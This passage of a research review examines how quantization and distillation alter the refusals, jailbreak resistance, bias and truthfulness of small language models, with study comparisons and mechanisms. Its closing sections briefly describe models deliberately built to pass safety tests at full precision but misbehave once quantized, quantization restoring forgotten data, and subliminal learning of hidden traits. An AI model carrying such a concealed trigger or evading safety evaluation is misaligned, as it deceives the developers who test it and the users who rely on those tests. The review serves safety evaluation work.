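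The largest losses appear in Kadadekar's comparison of 51 combinations of model and format. It covers six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Six combinations are baselines, at 16 bits where available, and the other 45 are GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ versions. Each combination received up to 735 prompts to measure quality and 468 to measure safety. To find out whether a team could skip the safety tests if quality had survived quantization, Kadadekar looked for "hidden-danger" versions, in which quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusals fell by at least 10, and found nine.

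| Model | Format | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | -68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | -61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | -55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | -0.8 | -22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | -20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | -1.5 | -15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | -13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | -0.3 | -12.3 |
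| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | -12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ versions, and the comparison includes only 11 such versions. Another two of the 11, both made from Qwen2.5 1.5B, declined in both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Kadadekar rejected nine of the 11 after all the safety checks. The other two appear to be the versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

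The quality score in the table is BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference answer. Llama's 8-point rise therefore doesn't mean that quantization made it more capable, but a team relying on such a score would have approved the version with the largest drop in refusals.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. Kadadekar is a single independent researcher, no model was larger than about 7 billion parameters, and no human read the answers. The 68-point loss comes from the study's direct measure of refusals. Using labels from the main AI judge, Gemma 3 12B, the largest change was 51 points for any GPTQ version and 57 for any AWQ version. For one version of Mistral, the refusal rates from the judge and a pattern-matching detector differed by 65 points. However, a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9%,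 and all the hidden-danger versions stayed in that category. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain losses of more than 50 points, but the losses of 12 to 16 points are much less certain.

A 4-bit model can also comply with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. Kaya tested 400 such prompts without forcing the start of the reply, and Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. A version that Kaya converted to MXFP4 had a compliance rate 16 percentage points lower than the original's. This result doesn't apply to gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained in MXFP4.

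Qwen2.5 3B, by contrast, produced more harmful continuations after quantization, but only when its reply began with compliant text. An AI judge found them in 18.0% of its 16-bit replies and 24.2% of its 4-bit replies. Kaya registered this comparison as the main test before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either setting.

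In one result from Al Hakim and colleagues, quantization sharply lowered a model's safety score but barely changed how often it gave harmful answers, the opposite of the hidden-danger pattern. Their GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.7% on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, compared with 76.5% for the original. But its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer rose by only 0.6 points, and its instruction-following score fell by one point. A team that relied on SafetyBench would have rejected a model that still refused English requests about as often as before.

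### Three and two bits

In the GGUF versions, refusals changed little until precision dropped below 4 bits. According to Kadadekar's main judge, the largest change in any model was under 3 points at every level from 8 bits down to 4. It was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 points at 2 bits. Kadadekar rejected three of the six 2-bit versions.

The least precise GGUF versions lost far fewer refusals than the worst 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. Kharinaev and colleagues likewise found that Llama was safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QUIP#. A customer who knows only the number of bits therefore can't rank two versions by safety.

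At 2 bits, ordinary errors also become more common. The linguists rated 13.5% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B quantized to 2 bits with QUIP# as unsafe, up from 7.4% for the original model. They classed a further 6.3% as errors, such as gibberish or repeated text, up from 0.7%. The share of safe answers therefore fell by about 12 points, but only about half of that drop came from an increase in unsafe answers.

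### Harmless requests, truthfulness and bias

A model that refuses more harmful requests after quantization may also refuse more harmless ones. Kaya checked this for Llama 3.2 3B, which had complied with fewer jailbreaks at 4 bits. The 4-bit model refused ordinary safe requests about as often as the original did, but it refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 percentage points more often. Quantization had probably made the model more likely to refuse requests in that style, rather than better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the registered tests.

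XSTest contains 250 safe requests that check for excessive refusals. Abbas and colleagues found that quantizing to 4 bits had almost no effect on the average refusal rate of their eight small models, which was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But Qwen2.5 0.5B refused 22 percentage points more and Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 15 points less, even though the two models come from the same family and were quantized with the same method.

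Truthfulness results depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Researchers often run TruthfulQA and HaluEval as multiple-choice tests, with two common ways of determining the model's answer. Cloze scoring appends each option to the question separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Lettered scoring lists all the options in the prompt, marked A, B and so on, and checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability.

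Abbas and colleagues applied both cloze and lettered scoring to the same models. On TruthfulQA, quantization had a significant effect in none of the 48 tests with cloze scoring but in 10 of the 32 with lettered scoring. On HaluEval, SmolLM2-1.7B at 4 bits appeared to gain 9.8 points with one variant of cloze scoring and to lose 13.6 with lettered scoring. Many of the small models choose letters partly by their position in the list, and quantization changes this tendency. The correct option always comes first in the TruthfulQA data, so a model that picks the first option more often after quantization appears more truthful. Across 64 comparisons on HaluEval and two other benchmarks, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10.

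Several studies measured social bias with BBQ or translations of it. BBQ asks about people from different groups, and some questions leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". Al Hakim and colleagues used a translated version that scores bias on these ambiguous questions from -1 to 1, where 0 means the model's guesses favour neither the stereotype nor its opposite. Apart from the broken Gemma version, no quantization method changed the score by more than 0.013 in English, Spanish, Dutch or Turkish.

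How often the models answered "unknown" changed much more. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave this answer to 68% of the ambiguous Spanish questions at full precision and 58% with GPTQ. Qwen2.5 7B's share in Turkish rose from 56% to 68% with AWQ. Even FP8 lowered Llama's share in Dutch from 66% to 60%. A bias score can be near zero despite such changes, because extra guesses in opposite directions cancel out. Abbas and colleagues report that Paxton and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in small models, where apparent reductions in bias often coincided with more abstentions.

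### Other languages

Quantization reduced the share of safe answers more in Korean and Arabic than in English. With GPTQ, Qwen2.5 7B's share fell from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic, while its English share changed by at most 0.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. FP8 again caused the smallest losses, at most 2.5 points in either language.

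Al Hakim and colleagues describe these falls as a deterioration in safety, but part of the change came from a rise in invalid answers. With GPTQ, Llama's safe answers in Korean fell from 15.2% to 6.9%, but its unsafe answers also fell, from 26.3% to 20.5%. Its invalid answers rose from 58.1% to 72.2%, so it had mostly become worse at Korean. Gemma did become less safe, as its unsafe answers in Korean rose from 40.8% to 46.6% and its invalid ones rose by only 1.5 points. In Qwen, unsafe and invalid answers each rose by 3 to 4 points.

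These effects are small next to the differences between languages. At full precision, Llama gave safe answers to 83% of the English requests and 15% of the Korean ones. Even if the exact served version were tested in English, the result would be a poor guide to how safely it answers Korean requests.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the method of quantization. Kadadekar measured a loss of more than 60 points in Llama 3.2 1B with both AWQ and GPTQ. Abbas and colleagues quantized the same model with NF4 and found that its non-refusals rose by 0.4 points. Both studies drew harmful requests from AdvBench, so the prompts alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

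The name of the method isn't enough to predict the result either. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused about 20 points less than the original. Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreaks, and Kaya's GPTQ version complied 5 points less than the original. The two researchers made their versions with different software and tested them on different prompts, so it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

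Kaya's experiment with random errors shows why two 4-bit versions of one model can behave differently. Kaya replaced the rounding errors in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B with random errors of the same size, in six arrangements for each model. Compliance changed little on average (+0.4 points for Qwen and -1.1 for Llama), but individual versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. The size of the error therefore did not determine the direction of the change. Any choice that alters the pattern of rounding, including group size, number format and calibration data, could alter the result.

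*Q-resafe* (2025), which compared quantization methods by attack success rate, warns that calibration datasets may also introduce safety risks when a method fine-tunes the model on them. Al Hakim and colleagues report from earlier work, including *Q-resafe*, that quantization-aware training weakened safety more than post-training quantization did. This is likely because such training preserves only the behavior its data covers, and a dataset of ordinary helpful answers contains few refusals.

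Benchmarks also differ in how much change they can show. AWQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.6 points on XSafety, the older set of questions that OpenSafetyMini was drawn from, compared with 3.6 points on the harder OpenSafetyMini. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench requests at 16 bits, so a small loss of caution might not show there. Each of the two shifts Kaya found appeared in only one of the two settings. When Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama disappeared.

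The judge can create an effect where there is none. Abbas and colleagues show how with a short formula. If π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that a detector recognises, and c is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone, then the measured refusal rate is

m = s·π + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Suppose that a model refuses 60% of requests at both precisions and that the detector correctly labels 95% of non-refusals (c = 0.95). If the detector recognises 90% of the refusals at 16 bits, it reports a refusal rate of 56%. If quantization changes the model's phrasing so that the detector recognises only 80% of refusals, it reports 50%. This looks like a 6-point loss of safety, although the model refuses as often as before. A detector that makes the same errors at both precisions can understate a real change, but it won't report a change when there is none.

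The first refusal detector searched the first 200 characters of each answer for 30 phrases. It missed refusals from one family of models that typed a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, and refusals that came after a long introduction. With a corrected detector, refusals fell by 4.7 points when models were quantized to 4 bits. After calibration with human labels, the fall was 3.6 points. Harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, because some of the answers that replaced refusals were harmless.

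Even the calibrated figure depends on the assumption that, among answers with the same automated labels, people would find the same share harmful at 16 bits and at 4 bits. If that share were 2.6 percentage points lower at 4 bits, the effect would disappear. The 51 relevant human labels are too few to rule this out.

In Kaya's main test the judge erred in the other direction. Harmful replies from Qwen2.5 3B increased by 6.2 points by its count and by 19.4 points by human labels, with an interval from 6 to 33. Most of the disagreements concerned replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as the model began to comply. Kaya was the only human labeller. Both sources support an increase, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

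Prasad and Pal (2026) varied precision and sampling temperature together. Abbas and colleagues describe the result as milder than most, with standard 4-bit quantization close to neutral for safety in most models and temperature having larger effects. This doesn't contradict the large losses that Kadadekar found in particular versions, since those could be exceptions. The experiments of Kaya and of Abbas and colleagues always took the most likely token, so they could not show the effect of temperature. If a served version differs from the tested one in both temperature and precision, the temperature may matter more.

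Studies from before 2025 included larger models, but many used easier tests. Several of the studies that Kharinaev and colleagues reviewed, including ones on Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B, relied on multiple-choice questions about truthfulness or bias. Jin and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that social biases mostly stayed the same and that truthfulness dropped with 2-bit GPTQ quantization. Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that a quantized 13-billion-parameter model resisted complex jailbreaks better than the original. Hong and colleagues (2024) considered moderate quantization largely harmless.

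Larger models may well be more robust to quantization. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues found larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. In Kadadekar's comparison, too, the three largest losses were in models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter models lost at most 16 points among the hidden-danger versions. But six models from four families aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of training. Kadadekar also warns against applying the results to models of 13 billion parameters or more without repeating the tests on them.

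## Why can safety behaviour change when general quality does not?

The first few tokens of a model's answer often determine whether it refuses, and for some requests the decision is close. A small rounding error can then reverse the decision while hardly affecting the model's other answers. This helps explain which requests flip, but not why one quantized version loses many refusals and another loses none. Kadadekar and Kaya both looked for signs inside models that would predict such losses and found no reliable ones. Most of the evidence comes from models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, although experiments on the key-value cache go up to 72 billion.

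### Close decisions

Suppose a model will either refuse a request or comply with it. The margin between the two options is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If refusal leads by 0.2, the model refuses with a probability of 55%, and a rounding error that shifts the margin by 0.3 towards compliance lowers this to 47.5%. If refusal leads by 3, the same shift lowers the probability only from 95% to 94%. At temperature 0, the model would now comply in the first case and still refuse in the second.

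*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this idea on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can compare two of them. It treats the quantized margin as the original margin m plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The chance of a flip is then Φ(−z), where z = |m|/σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That chance is 31% at z = 0.5 and 2% at z = 2. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had z below 2. The formula worked less well for models that judge answers by writing a verdict. A 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B changed 37.6% of its decisions where the formula predicted 23.6%, because it also flipped decisions with large margins.

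*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration in a model that picks from fixed options. The original model gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, but these accounted for 86% of the flips at 4 bits (NVFP4) and 98% at FP8. The 4-bit version still flipped its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident.

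There is less evidence on refusals themselves. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found that 4-bit quantization broke the refusals that were weakest in the original model. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses margins to explain why its models kept refusing while the bias in their open-ended answers grew worse at lower precision. However, the refusal rate on openly harmful requests fell by more than 60 points in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The 4-bit GGUF version of the same model hardly changed, so narrow margins alone can't explain these losses. The rounding errors in the AWQ and GPTQ versions may have pushed many decisions in the same direction.

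Quantization may also shrink margins instead of adding noise to them, as Wu and colleagues (2026) propose. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, found a narrower gap between the top two options even on questions the model still answered correctly. If a refusal's lead shrank from 3 to 2.4, the model's chance of complying under ordinary sampling would rise from about 5% to 8%, but a safety test at temperature 0 would miss the change because the model would still refuse.

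### What quality scores average away

A common quality check averages the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to each token of a reference text. In the example above, the fall from 55% to 47.5% lowers the logarithm for one token by 0.15, which lowers the average over a 200-token answer by less than 0.001.

Kaya measured this in a version of Llama 3.2 3B with half the usual 4-bit rounding error. It scored almost the same as the original, with a change of 0.005 per token, but complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. Checking likelihood can also raise a false alarm. The MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5 3B lost more likelihood than the other usable formats, but it continued harmful replies about as often as the original.

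Accuracy scores can also hide changes because, as *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out, newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 2.68% of one 4-bit reward model's decisions changed, but its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

Kadadekar also examined whether quality and safety tend to change together, by correlating 36 pairs of quality and safety measures across the quantized versions of each of six models. Every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. BERTScore and refusals, for instance, had a positive correlation in three models and a negative one in the other three. The individual correlations are uncertain because each model had only a few versions, but they don't support using a single quality threshold for all models.

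### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply. A model usually declines after opening with "I can't help" and complies after opening with "Sure". A rounding error that changes one of these tokens can therefore change the whole answer.

Kaya's results fit this account. When Qwen2.5 3B generated its own opening, the 16-bit original almost never complied with the plainly harmful requests, and quantization had a smaller effect. When the response was forced to start with two compliant tokens, the 4-bit version produced harmful continuations 6.8 percentage points more often than the original. The forced start had probably made compliance and refusal almost equally likely in many cases.

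Kadadekar found that versions that lost more refusals also began their refusals in more varied ways (an absolute correlation of 0.78). An index built from four such features flagged all ten versions in which refusals had fallen sharply while quality stayed about the same, and it put 23 of the 45 quantized versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the index's weights and cutoffs on these same versions, so it may do worse on others. The index also requires a sample of the model's refusals, so a team must collect the model's answers to harmful requests before using it.

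### Refusal directions and safety neurons

Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the activations on harmful requests and subtract the average on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. If refusal depends on one direction, rounding might damage it while leaving other abilities intact.

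However, the direction itself survives quantization well. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with LLM.int8() and AWQ. In every quantized version, a single direction still controlled refusal, and it arose at the same layer and token position as in the original. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, usually changed where it arose.

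Kadadekar compared the directions before and after quantization by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in all 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, including the one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, and did not distinguish the failing versions from the others. Kadadekar did not run this probe on the GGUF versions.

The refusal direction can stay the same while a request's activations move along it. Kaya measured this movement just before the model began or continued its reply. In 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B, the activations moved away from refusal, as expected. But they moved nearly as far in the MXFP4 version and in one version with random errors, neither of which complied more often. In Llama 3.2 3B, the movement correlated weakly with behaviour, but in the version whose behaviour changed most, the activations moved the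 opposite way from what was expected.

Another possibility is that rounding distorts the parts of the network most involved in safety more than the rest. Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. On average, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the ratio was about the same in versions that lost refusals and versions that kept them. Measures of the model's confidence and of its uncertainty about its first token didn't distinguish the two groups either. Kadadekar therefore doesn't claim a causal mechanism.

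### The pattern of the rounding errors

Kaya's experiment with random errors showed that the size of the error doesn't determine the direction of the change in safety. Kaya then reversed the sign of every real rounding error to test whether the pattern of errors determines it. For example, if rounding had lowered a weight from 0.62 to 0.60, the reversed version had 0.64. If any disturbance of this size weakened refusals, both the rounded model and the reversed one should have become less safe.

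The estimated effects of the real and reversed errors had opposite signs. The real errors raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies by 4.8 points, and the reversed ones lowered it by 3.0. In Llama, the real errors lowered compliance by 10.7 points, and the reversed ones raised it by 3.7. Neither reversed version differed significantly from the original, but each clearly differed from the version with the real errors. Halving or doubling the errors roughly halved or doubled the change in behaviour.

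Margins can therefore explain which requests are easiest to flip, but the pattern of errors determines whether the flips cancel out. That pattern depends on the format, even at the same number of bits. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, uses about 5 bits per weight once the scales are counted, and it caused no significant shift in either model. Another format that takes the same amount of storage raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies by 4.1 points.

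### Outliers in the key-value cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for losses caused by quantizing the cache. Its experiments used eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, with the weights left at 16 bits. Each cached key or value has many entries, called channels, and a few have much larger ranges than the rest. As with weights, the channels share a step size, which has to be large enough to fit these outliers. Suppose one channel spans 100 units and a channel important for refusal spans 2. Four bits give 15 steps of about 6.7 units, so the smaller channel's entire range fits inside a single step and its information is lost.

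Giving each channel its own step size should then restore the refusals, unless the channels that matter for refusal are themselves the large ones. Xu and colleagues ran this comparison on the most sensitive layer of each model and used the result to choose between smaller groups of channels, 16-bit storage for the critical layers, or both. The diagnosis identified the right kind of repair in all nine main models and in one further model. The full procedure took about 35 GPU-minutes and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. This evidence is stronger than what the weight experiments provide for any internal explanation, because the diagnosis could be used to predict which kind of repair would work. But it may not apply to errors in the weights.

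Qwen2.5 7B began to lose its refusals when quantized to 6 bits, while Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of its own down to 3 bits. A quality check would have caught Qwen's failure, which was a general breakdown. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 1,803-fold. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, but 15.2% of its refusals turned into compliance. That percentage leaves out responses that changed from compliance to refusal, so the net loss may be smaller.

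Even an 8-bit cache flipped some of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals. With FP8 caches in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, 7.1% or 30.3% of refusals flipped, depending on the FP8 format. Simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced values flipped only 0.2%.

### Calibration data without refusals

AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide which quantization errors matter most. If that text contains no harmful requests, the model never refuses while these methods measure its activations, so they may give little protection to weights that matter mainly for refusing. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this is a general weakness of methods designed only to reproduce the original model's outputs, because their objective does not penalise the loss of safe behaviour.

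Chhabra and Khalili provide some evidence from pruning, which can also use sample text to choose which weights to remove. They made two pruned versions of Llama 2 7B, using harmful requests and refusals as the sample text for the first and ordinary instructions for the second. Attacks that append a specially chosen string to the request succeeded 13% of the time on the first version and 24% on the second, compared with 9% on the original model. Without such a string, each pruned version answered 17% of the harmful requests. These tests used only 100 requests, and quantization might respond differently to the choice of text.

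When a quantization method also fine-tunes the model, the data can matter much more. *Q-resafe* measured this with AQLM on Llama 2 7B, using ten examples at a time. At 4 bits, the attack success rate was 18.5% with harmless examples and 77.4% with examples of harmful answers, compared with 0.3% for the original model. This result is better evidence of the danger of fine-tuning on bad data than of how AWQ or GPTQ select weights.

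Missing refusals in the sample text can't explain every loss of safety. Kaya's standard 4-bit versions used simple rounding with no sample text, and Qwen2.5 3B still became more likely to continue harmful replies. Abbas and colleagues also found fewer refusals with NF4, which needs no sample text.

### Repairs as tests of the explanations

If safety depends on a limited set of weights, repairing or protecting those weights should restore it. *Q-resafe* tries this in three steps:

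1. It sends the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, and labels the original's answer as the better one in each pair.
2. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by how strongly a change in it would affect the model's loss on sample data. By default it selects the top 60%, and it repeats the selection during training.
3. It trains the selected weights to make the better answers more likely, using direct preference optimization (DPO), and rounds the changes to the same low precision.

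*Q-resafe* lowered the attack success rate of 4-bit Llama 2 7B from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Training only the top 20% of weights took 0.5 GPU-hours but left the rate at 13.9%, so the relevant weights don't seem to be a very small group. On one quantized version, ordinary DPO and *Q-resafe* both lowered the rate to 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. Selecting which weights to train therefore saved time, but most of the safety improvement probably came from the training itself.

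A version of *Q-resafe* without training, which keeps the selected weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest, is a cleaner test. Al Hakim and colleagues use a similar method called critical weight protection. For each weight, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight on 128 harmful requests and subtract the sensitivity on ordinary instructions. They calculate a similar score for social bias and add the two. They keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and quantize the others with AWQ.

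| Repair without training | Model and measure | Original | 4-bit AWQ | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q-resafe* | Llama 2 7B, attack success at temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| *Q-resafe* | Gemma 7B, attack success at temperature 0.95 | 9.4% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
| Critical weight protection | Gemma 7B, harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer | 5.4% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Critical weight protection | Qwen2.5 7B, safe answers in Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
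| Critical weight protection | Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |

The first three rows fit the idea that rounding damaged important weights, but the Korean result doesn't. Protecting weights from damage should bring a model back towards the original, not make it more than four times as likely to answer safely. The mixture of rounded and unrounded weights evidently produced new behaviour. A developer could welcome this behaviour, but would need to test the repaired version separately.

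Protecting weights also takes a lot of memory. With 60% of its weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, a model averages 11.2 bits per weight, so Llama 3.1 8B would need about 11 GB instead of 4. Since most weights then have no rounding error, some of the benefit might come from protecting that many weights, regardless of which ones. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested protecting only 20% of Llama's weights, for an average of 6.4 bits. Its rate of harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%, still below the original's 6.1%, but its SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points.

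Newer methods try to prevent the damage during quantization. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* includes preserving safe behaviour in the objective that the quantizer minimises. It criticises *Q-resafe* for needing extra curated data and losing some of the efficiency that quantization is meant to provide.

### Deception, hidden behaviours and learned goals

Quantization might also change behaviours other than refusal. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that a 4-bit model complied more often with prompts that called for deception, although it still followed instructions coherently. Quantization affected deception more than it affected refusals of severe violations, possibly because many of the deception prompts were morally ambiguous. That fits the margin account, but being willing to deceive on request is different from pursuing a goal of the model's own.

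Kaya reports that Egashira and colleagues (2024, 2025) deliberately built models that were harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized. This works because many different 16-bit weights round to the same 4-bit value, so an attacker can make the full-precision model pass safety tests without changing the quantized model.

Ordinary quantization can bring back information that a developer tried to remove. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. This is probably because such training changes many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.64 and the quantizer rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.6 and the change is lost. The effects of safety training could be lost in the same way if they relied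 on equally small changes.

None of these experiments measures whether ordinary quantization changes a goal that a model acquired in training. Refusal tests are a poor substitute because a model could keep refusing harmful requests while its behaviour in other situations changed. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a way to compare how models internally recognise danger at different precisions. This could detect some changes that don't appear in refusals, but it doesn't directly measure a model's goals.

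## Do distilled models keep their teacher's safety behaviour?

A distilled student refuses harmful requests only if the model it started from already did, or if its training text teaches it to, whereas a quantized model starts with all of the original's refusals and may lose some to rounding. In experiments on open models, some students became less safe than their starting models, even when the training text was harmless or consisted mostly of a safe teacher's answers. Smaller commercial models, such as Gemini Flash and GPT-6 Sol, are harder to judge because their developers, although they publish safety tests, usually describe how these models relate to the larger model in vaguer terms than distillation.

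### What the training text leaves out

If a teacher's answers cover only mathematics and programming, the student has no refusals to copy, so its response to a harmful request depends on the model it started from. A pre-trained model that has only learned to predict text hasn't learned to refuse, and these answers won't teach it to. A model that has had safety training already refuses, but every new example trains it to begin its reply with a solution. Since the first few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, this training could weaken its refusals even if it contains no harmful requests.

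Training on the teacher's full probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because they too cover only the prompts that the developer chose.

### Three comparisons

Suppose the teacher refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, the student's starting model refuses 85%, and the student refuses 80%. A fourth model with the same size, starting model and training questions as the student, but trained on answers written by people, refuses 78%. The student's refusal rate is then 15 percentage points below its teacher's, 5 below its starting model's and 2 above the fourth model's.

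Comparing the student with its teacher shows whether the teacher's test results describe the student, and comparing it with its starting model shows what the training changed. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so only a comparison with the fourth model, which is fine-tuned without a teacher, can show whether learning from a teacher weakened them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data written or selected by people made models less safe. Most distillation experiments compare the student with its starting model, so they can't establish that distillation is worse for safety than other training.

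### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on text that R1 generated. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested all six in Chinese on recognising risky content and responding to risky requests.

On the recognition task, the undistilled base models averaged 76.17% and the six students averaged 74.0%, or 2.17 points less. A safety enhancement applied to the students and R1 itself then raised the average of all seven models by 10.72 points, from 73.63% to 84.35%. If these are simple averages, R1 scored about 71.4% before the enhancement (7 × 73.63 − 6 × 74.00).

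The students therefore scored above their teacher, R1, but below their base models. They would seem good at recognising risk for models of their family if compared only with R1, but damaged by distillation if compared only with the base models. A student that matched R1 exactly would have lost almost 5 points.

Harmful responses changed in the opposite direction, from 5.58% in the base models to a somewhat lower rate in the students. Recognising risky content is closer to knowledge than to behaviour, and one can change without the other. The abliterated Llama model, for example, kept its SafetyBench score while its answers became much less safe.

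After the safety enhancement, the students scored 83.12% on recognition and gave harmful responses 1.55% of the time, better than the base models on both counts. A developer can therefore make a student safer after distillation, but this produces another version that needs its own tests. The averages cover models of very different sizes, so one student could have become much less safe without the averages showing it.

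### Harmless tasks and safe teachers

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested student models that already had safety training. In several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made the students better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The prompt template used in training made the loss of safety behaviour worse. A template is the fixed text around a user's message, such as markers for where the message begins and ends. Two developers could therefore train the same student on the same teacher's answers and get different levels of safety because they formatted the questions differently. Someone who inspected only the answers would not see the difference.

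The researchers trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They expect a similar loss of safety behaviour when a developer retrains all the weights, though its size may differ. They used four sets of harmful requests and three automated judges, so a fault in one judge is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, distillation changes a student's style as well as its decisions, and a judge can confuse the two, as refusal detectors did in experiments on quantization.

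Including refusals in the training text doesn't guarantee a safe student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* tried to make open models resist jailbreaks in many languages by training them on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time, but the training made the students less safe.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* offers three explanations. The first is that students magnify the teacher's rare mistakes. If the teacher failed equally often on the training prompts, 10,000 answers would include about 310 harmful ones. That could be enough to damage the student's safety, since *Q-resafe* found that fine-tuning with ten harmful examples at a time made a quantized Llama 2 7B far less safe. The second is that o1-mini reasons before it refuses, but the student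 is trained only on the final response, so it can copy the wording of a refusal without learning which requests to refuse. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the student learned in its original safety training.

Retraining the students without the teacher's harmful answers would test the first explanation against the other two. If the students still became less safe, the teacher's mistakes could not be the main cause, and choosing a safer teacher would not be enough to prevent this.

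### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that appear nowhere in its training text, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a student on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

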